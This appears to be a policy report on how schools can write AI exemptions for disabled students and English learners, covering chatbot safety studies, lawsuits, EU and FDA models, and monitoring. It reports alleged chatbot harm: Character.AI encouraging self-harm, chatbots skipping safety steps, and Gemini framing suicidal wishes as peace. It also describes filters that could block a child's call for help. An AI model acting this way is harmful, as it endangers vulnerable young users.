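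The 11 autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether this was bad. One appreciated advice that might prevent burnout. Another said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Both reactions are reasonable, but a lonely teenager who asks every week and is always told to rest at home could become lonelier. The models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Either way, a school can reduce the risk by leaving the diagnosis out of a chatbot's instructions and instead describing what the student needs, such as short sentences and no idioms. Some interviewees preferred to describe their traits in much the same way.

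The way a chatbot talks may matter most to children who are already struggling. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15 two conversations about being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there, while in the other it gave similar advice but explained that AI has no feelings. More children preferred the first chatbot, and those who did had weaker relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. The children only read the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that a warm chatbot makes children dependent. Fifteen had an autism diagnosis, too few to draw conclusions about autistic children.

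### The Texas lawsuit against Character.AI

The best-known allegation that a chatbot harmed an autistic teenager comes from a Texas lawsuit filed in December 2024. According to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), the suit alleges that a Character.AI chatbot told the 17-year-old that self-harm "felt good". When he complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot allegedly expressed sympathy for children who murder their parents.

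Associated Press (2026) reported that Character.AI's maker and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several such cases, including in Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve the agreements. Later reports on whether they did are hard to find. With a settlement, no court would decide whether the chatbot harmed the boy.

The case is a good reason to keep companion services out of schools. Lawsuits against OpenAI matter more for exemptions because they concern a general-purpose chatbot. Fortune (2026) reported in January that these lawsuits were continuing. In one, the family of a 16-year-old boy in California claims that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach".

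### How chatbots respond to teenagers in distress

Chatbots still miss many signs that a teenager is in danger, even when they know the user's age. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations. Clinicians wrote the scenarios and helped develop 22 safety criteria. One AI model played a teenager aged 13 to 17, and another scored the replies.

Each chatbot went through the scenarios with and without an extra prompt that gave the user's age range and instructions to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid fostering emotional dependence. The prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, and a failure could be a missing step as well as harmful advice, so these rates aren't the odds that a single conversation goes wrong.

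The prompt reduced failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved replies only partly met the standard. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. This is the most worrying result for the tenth grader, because a student who struggles to describe her feelings may only hint at them.

A student who believes she has nobody to tell may well refuse outside help. When the simulated teenager refused it, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt, but by only 1.6 points with it. When the chatbots' written reasoning showed that they had noticed a risk but decided to skip or delay a necessary step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help.

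These results are limited because no real teenagers took part and the AI scorer's agreement with the clinicians was only moderate on replies where a criterion applied.

A chatbot's kind tone is a poor sign that its reply is safe. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports a conversation in which Gemini described a suicidal user's wish to escape as a "desire for peace". Gemini suggested distractions but didn't mention safety or where to get help. A teacher skimming that reply might find it caring.

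### Does safety differ between languages?

The quality of chatbots' answers varies by language, sometimes unpredictably. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) asked models the same questions in several languages and found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. An AI model scored the answers, and it might have been biased against Hindi. To check, the researchers translated some answers from English into Hindi and others from Hindi into English. Those originally written in English still scored higher, so the Hindi answers really were worse.

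The differences are larger in some products than in others. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages and found that the strongest commercial models were generally the most consistent across languages. Models built for medicine weren't reliably consistent. Scores also depended on whether experts had reviewed the translated questions, so a district that tests a chatbot with machine-translated questions may get a misleading result.

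Scores also depend on who grades the answers. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) used 30 open-ended health questions in six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 in Korean, 0.68 in Swahili, 0.54 in Yoruba, 0.52 in French and 0.44 in English. An AI model graded the English answers, while pairs of human experts graded the others, so the English score isn't comparable with the rest and doesn't show that English speakers get the worst health advice. Stricter French experts could also explain part of the gap between Swahili and French.

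A good average can also hide unsafe answers. *HerHealthEval* (2026), which tested models on women's health questions, warns that models can seem robust on accuracy and consistency while getting much worse at handling uncertainty and safety. For example, a chatbot might explain period pain correctly in two languages but leave out the advice to see a doctor in one of them.

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3-32B the same social media posts in English and Chinese and asked how severe the writer's depression was. In Chinese, the models underestimated the severity more often and missed more stigmatizing remarks about mental illness. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of these remarks in English and 42.8% in Chinese.

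That is a small difference, and both rates are poor. But models are trained on plenty of Chinese text, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain it. Xu and Hu suggest that the models may have absorbed different social attitudes from each language. Translation could also have softened some of the posts, although the researchers checked for this. The models only sorted posts into categories, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot would reply to a Chinese-speaking teenager.

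Tests of how chatbots respond to teenagers in crisis are hard to find in languages other than English. Mock and colleagues leave multilingual conversations for future work. So nobody can assure a district that a chatbot will respond as well to a student writing in another language as it does to one writing in English.

### Choosing a response

A district can reduce these risks in four main ways, and it can combine them. Each has a drawback for a student who has few people to talk to.

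#### Single-purpose tools

The simplest protection is a tool that can't hold a conversation. The tenth grader could use software with no chat box that takes in a page and returns a shorter one. If she typed in her message about lunch, she would get back a simpler version of it. She couldn't ask it what a breadline was, so she would need a glossary or a teacher nearby.

With a single-purpose tool, she would also lose a chatbot to confide in, though the school never meant to provide one for that. The tool can't detect that she is in trouble, so adults still have to watch for signs of it.

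Tools that carry a student's own words to other people need different treatment from chatbots. If the ten-year-old girl wants to say "I want to die", her speech tablet has to say it. If the boy types *me quiero morir*, his app has to translate it accurately. A safety filter that blocked the sentence or replaced it with a hotline number could stop a teacher from learning that the child needs help. The district should check that these tools convey such messages without blocking them or changing their meaning.

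#### A general chatbot with functions switched off

A restricted chatbot may be the best choice for students who need to ask follow-up questions. The district can ask the supplier to turn off personas, romantic role-play and messages that invite the student back, and can instruct the chatbot to stay on schoolwork and use a plain style. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the chatbot that explained it had no feelings scored lower than the warmer one for emotional closeness (2.83 compared with 3.62 out of 5), but also for perceived helpfulness (3.88 compared with 4.29).

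Instructions can't make an unsafe product safe. In the study by Mock and colleagues, failure rates with the teen-aware prompt still ranged from 7.5% for the best chatbot to 43.6% for the worst, so the district should test the exact model and settings that students will use.

A chatbot restricted to schoolwork also needs an exception for distress. If it responds to "I don't want to be here anymore" with "I can only help with reading", a student who took a risk by confiding may not try again. *Debate*, an article on young people's mental health, argues that the chatbot should offer a brief, structured exercise that researchers have tested, rather than a scripted refusal or an open-ended imitation of therapy. In a school, the reply should also direct the student to a person who can help that day.

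#### Crisis referral tested in the student's language

A referral helps only if the student can use it. A phone number is little use to a girl who can't speak, as is an English-only counselor to a boy who has just arrived from Honduras. The district should test each contact to confirm that someone answers in the right language, by text as well as by phone.

It should also test whether the chatbot gives the referral when a student needs it. A bilingual counselor can write about 20 messages the way local teenagers write, including some that mix Spanish and English. Some should be explicit, and others should only hint at the risk. Staff enter the messages through a test account, so no student has to take part, and continue each conversation for several turns. They turn down the first offer of help in some conversations. The counselor then checks whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about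 immediate safety, and gave a contact a student could use.

If the chatbot gets all 20 right, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, so a pass doesn't justify leaving a student in crisis to a chatbot. Adding software that scans students' messages and alerts staff doesn't justify it either, because that software also makes errors.

This response places almost no burden on a lonely student, but the district has to repeat the work for each language and after each major update.

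#### A ban on companion chatbots with no exemption

New York City's ban on companion chatbots may or may not allow exemptions. The argument against them is that the students most likely to qualify may also be the most likely to become attached to a chatbot. But some of them find comfort in a companion. *What Parents Can See* (2026) collected posts from forums for parents and teenagers. One person wrote, "I have no-one else to talk to", and others valued the chance to practice social skills.

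The evidence on loneliness is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some studies link heavy use of AI companions to more loneliness and less contact with people. Lonely people may also use companions more. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt supported by AI were later less lonely, but they also became more anxious about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. Students with strong support from real people gained more and were at less risk. If the same is true of younger students, those with little support from real people, who seem to need companion chatbots most, would benefit least and face the most risk.

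That is reason enough for a school to ban companion chatbots on its own systems without exempting anyone. The ban should define these chatbots by what they are designed to do, so that it doesn't cover a speech device with a friendly voice. An autistic student can still rehearse a conversation with a tool that plays a set scene, such as ordering lunch, and then stops. A speech therapist or teacher can choose the scenes and discuss them with the student afterwards.

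The ban doesn't cover a student's phone at home, so it both restricts and protects her less than it seems to. A student who relies on a companion chatbot may still miss it at school, where lunch can be the loneliest part of the day. Before the ban starts, someone who knows the student should ask what the chatbot does for her and arrange for a person to do some of it. For the tenth grader, that might mean a lunch group twice a week and a counselor she can message.

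## Writing an exemption that keeps safeguards in place

A district can test speech apps, hire translators and switch off a chatbot's persona, but students can't count on these safeguards unless the exemption requires them. The European Union's exception to its ban on emotion recognition and the American system for giving patients medicines not yet approved by regulators are useful models because both exemptions come with duties.

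### The EU exception for emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in education. According to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the main reason is that the imbalance of power leaves employees and students particularly vulnerable. Lawmakers also doubted the science, since people express emotions very differently. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so it doesn't cover software that judges the mood of an essay from its words.

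The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. In its guidelines on banned practices, the European Commission gives the examples of systems that help students with autism and systems that improve accessibility for blind or deaf people, for instance by helping them understand how others feel. A blind student might use an app that tells her a classmate is annoyed. An app that told her only that the classmate was frowning wouldn't need the exception, because the Commission doesn't count describing a visible expression as emotion recognition.

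The Commission reads the exception narrowly. A school must have an explicit need beyond its own convenience. It has to consider whether something less intrusive would work, limit how long it uses the system and on whom, and use the data for nothing else. The Commission suggests first getting a written expert opinion on the particular use. A school can't use the exception to scan students for depression or measure their motivation. The guidelines limit therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, but don't make clear whether an accessibility app needs one too.

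A system that qualifies for the exception falls into the Act's *high-risk* category. The supplier has to assess and reduce the risks, make sure the system is accurate and design it so that people can oversee it. The exception therefore replaces a ban with duties, whereas Florida's bill would have lifted supervision without replacing it.

Most of those duties don't apply yet. The ban took effect in February 2025, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. A system that reaches the market before then is exempt unless it is substantially modified later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A public school that buys one in early 2027 could use it for more than three years without these checks, and a private school might never need them. The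 European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems.

Permitted systems therefore have fewer checks than lawmakers intended, but data protection law and the conditions on the exception still apply. Since August 2, 2026, anyone who uses emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it, no later than their first exposure, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. In the blind student's case, this protects the classmates whose faces her app analyzes. A school can avoid the EU's gap by making its duties start on the same day as the permission.

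The high-risk duties also won't apply to the most common assistive tools. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a learning companion that reads text aloud and adjusts the font for a student with dyslexia, which they don't class as high-risk if the school doesn't use it for grading. By contrast, the draft does class real-time translation between a traffic control center and drivers as high-risk. The classification sensibly depends on what could go wrong in a particular use, but this means that a European school would have to write most of its own conditions for text-to-speech.

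### Expanded access to unapproved medicines

In the United States, *expanded access* sometimes lets a patient get a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hasn't approved. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening condition, no comparable treatment and no way to join a clinical trial of the drug. The potential benefit must justify the risk, and supplying the drug must not interfere with the trials needed for approval.

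The FDA's *Expanded Access* page describes duties shared among several parties. A doctor takes responsibility for the patient's care and for reporting, and the company agrees to supply the drug. An ethics board reviews the treatment plan and the consent form to make sure the patient understands what the treatment is. The FDA then decides whether treatment may go ahead.

The FDA almost always agrees. In fiscal year 2016 it approved 99.4% of 1,554 requests for drugs and 96.6% of 203 requests for biologics (medicines made from living material, such as vaccines), according to RAPS, a professional society for people in medical regulation. Together, that is about 16 refusals in 1,757 requests, or 0.9%. In each of the three previous years, it approved between 98.9% and 99.3% of requests.

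Critics find these figures misleading because they count only the patients whose requests reached the FDA. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access INDs* reports their complaint that barriers keep vast numbers of patients from asking at all. A doctor must be willing to do the work, and the company must agree before the FDA has a request to approve. The FDA has said that most refusals come from companies, which often cite supply or safety, RAPS reported. Campaigners for easier access suspect that companies really fear that a patient's bad reaction will delay the drug's approval or lead to a lawsuit. An FDA official called the fear of delay "urban lore", according to Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access Data Can Support Approval Decisions, US FDA Says*, but many companies still hesitate.

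The FDA has tried to simplify the process without dropping any duties. In a statement on these changes, it estimated that the application form takes a doctor about 45 minutes on average and usually needs one attachment. For a single patient, one member of the ethics board, rather than the whole board, can now approve the treatment. In an emergency, the FDA can authorize treatment by phone, and the doctor sends the paperwork within 15 working days.

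The comparison with schools has limits. An AI tool that reads a worksheet aloud is much less dangerous than an experimental drug, and many students have a legal right to the help they are asking for. Schools can also often provide an alternative, such as a human reader or interpreter, whereas patients qualify for expanded access because nothing else is available. A family can freely refuse an AI tool only if the school provides that alternative.

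### Drafting the exemption

A sound exemption has nine elements. All of them cost something, and the drafter should know who will pay.

| Element | What it prevents | What it costs, and who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI that saves staff time without helping the student | A little drafting time for the district |
| Permitted functions | A reading aid that also works as a chatbot | Setup time for IT staff, and the loss of some useful features for the student |
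| Decision-maker and deadline | Requests that nobody answers | Staff time for the district |
| Vetting for the actual users | A tool that works for most people but not for these students | Evidence from the supplier, and paid testers for the district |
| Human review | Mistakes in health, safety or legal information | Translators' fees for the district, and some delay for families |
| Data limits | Exposure of a disability or a family's immigration history | Less data for the supplier, and sometimes less personalization for the student |
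| Non-AI alternative | Consent under pressure, and no help when the software fails | Interpreters and aides, usually the largest expense, for the district |
| Named adult | Everyone assuming that someone else is checking | Several hours a month for a teacher, unless the district frees the time |
| Expiry date | Approval that outlasts the need or the product | Repeated reviews for the district, and some worry for families |

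#### Purpose and permitted functions

The statement of purpose should be specific, because people will turn to it when the rest of the clause is unclear. "To let the student communicate, read and follow lessons" would help a principal decide whether to allow a new feature, whereas "to support diverse learners" could justify almost anything. The Commission's refusal to count a school's own convenience is also worth copying, especially where schools are short of specialist staff.

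The list of functions needs a final sentence stating that the product's other functions remain restricted. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the EU ban unclear on this point, giving the example of software that transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. A deaf student's captioning app could raise a similar problem if an update started labeling speakers as "angry". The added sentence would require the school to keep that feature off until someone approved it.

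#### Decisions and deadlines

If a reviewer approves 99% of requests, the review may be unnecessary. For an experimental drug, it is probably still justified, because a rare mistake could kill someone. But a school district that approves nearly every request for text-to-speech is mostly making students wait. It should vet the product once and let everyone who needs it start the same day.

Tools that aren't on the approved list need an individual decision, and ten school days is a reasonable limit for making it. If the deadline passes, the request should go automatically to a named senior official, so that the family doesn't have to chase it. Until the decision is made, the student uses the closest approved tool or keeps the one she already has.

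#### Vetting for the actual users

The district can start by asking the supplier for the two disclosures that the Educating All Learners Alliance wants, one on the model's weaknesses (a *model card*) and one on how well the product meets accessibility standards (an *accessibility conformance report*). Neither is enough alone. For example, an app with a good accessibility report may let a blind student operate every button but still misread her chemistry homework.

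The district then has to test the product with people like those who will use it, and the test should include sentences they would write. The alliance cites research from Penn State in which AI tools that judge a text's tone flagged sentences containing words such as "blind" or "deaf" as toxic or negative, even when the meaning was neutral. A speech device with a filter like that could block a girl from saying "I'm deaf in this ear".

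When students use several tools together, the district should test the combination. The European Commission's draft similarly classifies AI components that jointly influence a decision as one system, so a supplier can't avoid the high-risk duties by splitting a product into parts that look harmless.

#### Human review

The phrase "subject to human oversight" is common in AI policies but does very little. The Commission's draft doesn't let a supplier reclassify a high-risk system as low-risk just by requiring human involvement. An exemption should likewise specify which outputs need review, who is qualified to review them and whether review comes before anyone relies on the text. For translation, the district can use the three groups described earlier, which reserve translators and interpreters for health, safety, legal rights and sensitive conversations.

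#### Data limits

An exempted student's data can reveal more than a classmate's. A list of students allowed to use text-to-speech is partly a list of students with dyslexia. A translation app may store the sentence "my father is afraid to drive to work", from which a stranger could infer a lot about the family's immigration status. The school has no reason to collect that information, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Plyler v. Doe* (1982) that states cannot deny children a free public education based on their immigration status.

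The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires written permission before a school releases a student's records. But it has an exception for school officials with a legitimate educational interest, and schools commonly treat software suppliers as school officials. The family may therefore never get a consent form, so much of the protection has to come from the contract. The contract should require the supplier to:

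- use the data only to provide the service, and not to train models or advertise;
- pass it to nobody else without the district's written agreement;
- delete recordings and conversations within a fixed time, such as 30 days, or immediately if the tool works without storing them;
- tell the district before handing data to a court or government agency, unless the law forbids it;
- give parents access to what it holds, in a language they can read.

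Deletion is the strongest of these terms, because a supplier can't leak or hand over what it no longer has. But once a translation is deleted, nobody can use it to work out what went wrong. The school can keep a copy of any important document it sends to a family, while the supplier deletes everything else.

By default, the girl who speaks through a tablet should not be recorded, since nobody records her classmates' conversations. Her family may choose to let the device learn the words she uses, preferably without sending them to the supplier.

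Vetting raises a privacy problem, because a district can't tell whether an app fails students with dyslexia without knowing which testers have dyslexia. The EU's amended AI Act, as published on EUR-Lex, lets companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't work. Companies must also control who has access, share the data with nobody else and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A district could copy these conditions for its own tests.

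Small districts can get help negotiating with suppliers. According to the Educating All Learners Alliance, many districts have worked through the Student Data Privacy Consortium to add protections to suppliers' contracts.

#### An equally good alternative without AI

A parent's consent to a translation app means little if refusing it would leave their child sitting through science without understanding it. The school therefore has to offer an alternative, such as a bilingual aide or a person who reads the test aloud. This also serves as a backup when the network goes down.

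An alternative to the AI tool is the hardest part of the exemption to provide. A rural district with one Somali-speaking student may not find an aide within a hundred miles, though it can probably reach an interpreter by video. For the girl with the tablet, no human assistant could match having her own voice. Her alternative might be the same device with AI prediction switched off, which would be slower. The exemption should require an alternative that is equally effective for the task. Where none exists, the school should tell the family and record what it can offer.

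#### A named adult and an expiry date

In expanded access, one doctor is responsible for the patient. A student needs a similar person, who knows what the tool is for, can reach the IT staff and is available when the student has a problem. A special education or language teacher is the obvious choice. But some doctors refuse this work, and a teacher with 40 such students would also have good reason to refuse. The district should include this work in the teacher's hours and name a deputy for days when the teacher is away.

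The expiry date should apply to the approval of the tool, so that nobody has to prove every year that a child still has cerebral palsy. A year is a sensible maximum because the IEP team must already review the plan at least that often and can discuss the tool at the same meeting. The general policy may need reviewing more often. The Educating All Learners Alliance cites the school district in Santa Ana, California, whose AI guidance requires a review every six months.

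### Do extra conditions burden disabled people unfairly?

Every condition in an exemption risks making disabled students and English learners work for something that others get automatically. Federal disability rules already bar public bodies from charging disabled people extra for the aids they need. An exemption process that takes up a family's evenings imposes a similar burden.

This objection is strong against conditions that fall on the student but much weaker against those that fall on the supplier or the district. The drafter should assign each duty in the clause to the supplier if possible, otherwise to the district, and failing that to the school. The family should have to do only what nobody else can, such as explaining what the child needs, and the student only what depends on her, such as trying the tool and saying whether it helps.

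The difference in total work is also enormous. In New York City, an exemption by status could cover more than 300,000 students. If each one needed a form that took 45 minutes, as a request for expanded access does, the forms would take:

300,000 × 0.75 hours = 225,000 hours

That would take about 110 people working full-time for a year. If the city instead vetted 50 products and spent 100 hours on each, it would need 5,000 hours, and the families would have no form to fill in.

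Students should keep the tool when paperwork is unfinished or a review runs late. The IDEA has a similar rule, known as "stay put", which generally keeps a child in their current placement while the parents and the district dispute a change. English learners have no equivalent, so the exemption should give them one.

A district that can miss every deadline without consequences may never finish a review. Those consequences should fall on the institutions. The district can withhold a supplier's renewal payment until the test results arrive, and the superintendent can publicly report overdue reviews to the school board. Schools should treat a known danger differently from a late form. If an app starts giving wrong doses, the school should switch off that function the same day and provide the alternative.

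Some burden will remain. A family waiting for a translator to check a letter gets it later than English-speaking families do, and a student who tests an app misses part of a lesson. The district should keep these burdens small and drop any condition that nobody can justify by a specific risk.

### A fourth grader who needs translation and text-to-speech

Suppose a fourth grader named Linh moved from Vietnam to an American school two years ago. She speaks Vietnamese well and is learning English. She has dyslexia and reads slowly in both languages. Her IEP calls for text-to-speech, and her language teacher wants her to have translation in science and social studies.

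A translation on the screen is little use to Linh, because she would have to read it. She needs an app that photographs the worksheet, translates it and reads the Vietnamese aloud. Each step can introduce mistakes. If the app recognizes 98% of sentences correctly, translates 90% of those correctly and pronounces 97% of the results clearly, the share that reaches her intact is:

0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 86%

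These figures are invented, but they show why the district has to test the whole process. A test of the translation alone would give 90%. A test with English-speaking students with dyslexia would miss the translation errors, and a test with Vietnamese speakers who read well would miss the pronunciation errors.

#### A weak clause

> This policy does not apply to students with disabilities or English learners.

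Linh qualifies for the exemption on two grounds, so she can use any AI product for anything. In science, she opens a general-purpose chatbot and photographs the worksheet. It translates and answers the questions, and she copies the answers. In reading class, the other students sound out "temperature" while the chatbot reads it to her. At lunch, she tells the chatbot that nobody wants to sit with her. In the afternoon, the nurse uses the same chatbot to translate a letter about Linh's peanut allergy and sends the translation to her parents without having it checked.

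The clause that let Linh use too much AI on Wednesday leaves her with none on Thursday, when a substitute sees the chatbot, remembers that the school has banned AI and closes the laptop. The clause permits Linh to use the chatbot, but it doesn't give her an adult to call or anything to use instead, so she spends the lesson looking at a page she can't read.

#### A stronger clause

A district could adapt the following text:

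> 1. A student may use AI under this section to communicate, read or follow lessons despite a disability or limited English. A staff shortage is not a sufficient reason.
> 2. The student may use the functions listed in her IEP, 504 plan or language record. Every English learner may also use the district's approved translation tools from the first day. All other functions remain under the restriction.
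> 3. The student may start using an approved tool immediately. The IEP team, 504 team or language teacher decides on any other tool within ten school days. If the request is still undecided, it goes to the director of student services, who decides within five.
> 4. The district approves a tool only after testing it with people who have similar disabilities and speak the same languages as its intended users. It must also test the tool alongside any other tools those users need. The supplier must disclose known weaknesses.
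> 5. A qualified translator reviews any translation that concerns health, safety, discipline or legal rights before the school sends it. In an emergency, the school may send it first, with a warning and an interpreter's phone number.
> 6. The supplier may use student data only to provide the service, and must delete it within 30 days. Staff may not enter a diagnosis or immigration details.
> 7. The family may refuse a tool at any time. If it does, or if the tool fails, the school must provide equally effective help without AI.
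> 8. The school names an adult who is responsible for the student's use of the tool, and a deputy. Every teacher and substitute receives a list of the tools the student may use.
> 9. Each approval lasts up to one year. If a review or other paperwork is late, the student keeps the tool. If the district refuses to renew it, she keeps it until a replacement works.
> 10. Every other safeguard in this policy continues to apply, unless the student's plan or language record explains why it would block her access.

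Utah's exemption removed the internet filter along with the limits on taking a device home. The last paragraph instead keeps each safeguard unless someone who knows the student gives a reason to remove it. The girl with the speech tablet would need one line in her IEP to exempt her conversations from teacher supervision, and she would keep the filter.

#### What changes in Linh's day

In science, Linh uses an approved app with no chat box. It reads the explanation aloud in Vietnamese through her headphones and shows the main terms in English. She has to answer the questions herself but can dictate her answers in Vietnamese. In reading class, her plan allows text-to-speech for discussing stories but not for practicing words, so she sounds out "temperature" with everyone else.

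A translator checks the letter about Linh's allergy before it goes home on Wednesday with a phone number her parents can call. On Thursday, a substitute teacher finds the app on a list beside the attendance sheet. When the network fails that afternoon, Linh's language teacher arranges for a Vietnamese interpreter to explain the worksheet by phone. This is slower than the app, but Linh can take part in the lesson.

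Under the stronger clause, Linh loses the chatbot's explanations of words she doesn't know, which the app can't provide. If the Vietnamese-speaking aide comes only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, she may wait a day to find out what "evaporation" means. Her IEP team could add a picture glossary that reads its definitions aloud in Vietnamese, so she could look up most of these words without an open-ended chatbot.

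## Monitoring exempted use and responding to failures

An app that translates Linh's worksheets well in September can get worse after an update in February, and her family may not notice. Someone has to keep checking the tools after students start using them.

### What to record

For each exempted tool, a district needs to record:

- the product, its version and what students use it for;
- how many outputs someone checked and how many were wrong, with harmful errors counted separately;
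- complaints from students, families and staff, and how long each one took to resolve;
- days when a student had no working tool;
- all of these results by disability and by language, and by both together for students like Linh.

It is easy to forget that the meaning of an error count depends on the number of checks. Three errors in ten checks is a disastrous rate, while three in 10,000 may be better than a human translator would manage.

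*How Districts Can Align AI with Students’ Civil Rights* (Burch, Byon and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar yearly record for a few high-stakes tools. The record would break down use and outcomes by disability, language status, race and income, and could fit on one page. Of the 27 large urban districts the researchers surveyed, only about half had a protocol for assessing algorithmic bias or were developing one. That share may be too high, because when officials from the same district gave conflicting answers, the researchers counted the more favorable one. The Google Foundation funded the work.

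The breakdown matters because an average can hide a failure in a small group. Suppose a district checks 1,000 translated worksheets, 980 in Spanish and 20 in Somali, and finds ten bad ones in each language. The error rate is 2% overall, but 1% in Spanish and 50% in Somali. The next year, the Spanish errors fall to five and the Somali errors rise to 14. The overall rate improves to 1.9%, although the app now gets 70% of the Somali worksheets wrong.

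"Students with disabilities" is too broad a group for the same reason. The speech recognizers described earlier worked far better for people with mild speech impairments than for people with severe ones.

### How much do clean checks prove?

If a tool makes a harmful error at a rate of *p*, and each check is independent of the others, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

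(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Checks with no harmful error | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An app that passes a hundred checks without a harmful error could still have a true error rate of 3%. If it did, a student who used it on 20 texts a week would get a harmful error more than once every two weeks, on average.

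A dozen users of one language provide little evidence of how well the app will work for other speakers. Suppose 12 students in a district use the app in Somali, and a translator checks one text for each and finds no harmful errors. The true rate of harmful errors could still be 22%. Checking 25 texts for each student would give 300 checks, but they wouldn't be independent. If the app can't handle one student's dialect, all 25 of that student's texts may go wrong. The district would know much more about those 12 students, but it would still have only 12 cases from which to predict how the app will work for the next Somali speaker who enrolls.

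The rule also assumes that the checker picks texts at random and catches every harmful error. A checker who catches only 80% of them would have to allow for a harmful-error rate of up to 3.75% after 100 clean checks.

### Finding failures in small groups

Districts can pool their checks. If ten districts each do 30 checks in Somali and find no errors, each can rule out only error rates above about 10%, but together they can rule out rates above 1%. Burch and colleagues suggest that county education offices and regional agencies run or combine these reviews for districts that lack the staff. The districts have to use the same version of the product with the same settings, or the combined figure won't apply to any of them. Pooling also protects privacy, because one district's results for deaf Somali speakers might describe a single child.

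Targeted checks find faults faster than random ones. A translator can concentrate on doses, negatives and names, and run the same 50 difficult sentences after every update. These results don't show how often the tool fails in ordinary use, so the district should record them separately from the random checks.

User reports require few resources and cover situations that nobody samples, such as what the girl with the speech tablet says at lunch. A report is good evidence of a problem, but problems can also go unreported because people often can't see the errors. Reporting has to be easy for the people concerned. The girl could have a button on her tablet for "that's not what I meant", and the mother of the boy with the translation app could leave a voice message in Spanish.

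Burch and colleagues want districts to set limits in advance on how much a tool's results may differ between groups, and to suspend or narrow its use if the differences exceed those limits. This works for large groups, but among 12 users a single failure is a rate of 8%, and zero failures is weak evidence that the tool is reliable. For a small group, a better trigger is any confirmed error that could have injured someone or deprived a family of a legal right.

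### Does New York City evaluate exempted use?

New York City has published no plan to evaluate how AI works for the students it exempts. New York City Public Schools is developing "a limited evaluation plan for the pilots", its trials of AI teaching tools in high schools. The NYC Mayor's Office says the pilots will involve at most 50,000 students in general education classes. Some of those students will have disabilities or be learning English, but a trial of a writing program won't show whether a speech tablet or a translation app works.

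The city's Technology in Schools Coalition, whose report is due in April 2027, is responsible for assessing the moratorium and the pilots. It could reasonably treat the exemption as part of the moratorium, but its published brief doesn't require it to. In the press release, Assemblymember Robert Carroll, who serves on the panel advising the city, spoke of "preserving appropriate exceptions for children with disabilities" but didn't mention English learners.

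The city has also promised to review every tool and continuously collect user feedback. That could catch some failures in exempted use, but the city hasn't explained how it will collect the feedback or whether it will separate the results by disability and language. No fuller plan seems to have appeared since September.

Any evaluation would start with little hard data on how much AI schools use, as city officials have admitted, according to Chalkbeat. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that Chancellor Samuels acknowledged schools may have AI tools beyond the 38 programs the city identified, because companies add features through updates. He said suppliers "absolutely must communicate that to us". Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, objected to leaving schools to work out afterwards whether their software complies, and wants the city to start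 "at the source".

Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* (2026), an essay by an education technology researcher, urges the city to publish the outcomes it will measure, the data it will collect and the names of its research partners. It suggests evaluating the writing program by checking whether students use it, watching them work, and comparing essays from 2023 and 2027 on the same assignment. These proposals are for the pilots, but the approach would also suit exempted tools. For example, an observer could count how often students with speech devices join a class discussion with prediction on and with it off.

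A basic check of translation would be affordable. If reviewers checked 300 texts in each of ten languages and spent five minutes on each text, the work would take:

10 × 300 × 5 minutes = 250 hours

That would take one person about six weeks, and a team of ten translators much less, so the city could finish it before the coalition reports. For languages that only a few students speak, the city would have to pool results with other districts.

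Families in New York City have no clear way to report a failure. BetaNYC's *NYC paused AI in its classrooms* (2026) found no published complaint process, no way to appeal and no directory of the tools each school uses. Staff can look up approved tools by logging in to a city website. The policy page directs parents to their principal, or to the school's leadership team or local education council, but sets no deadline for a reply.

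### When monitoring does harm

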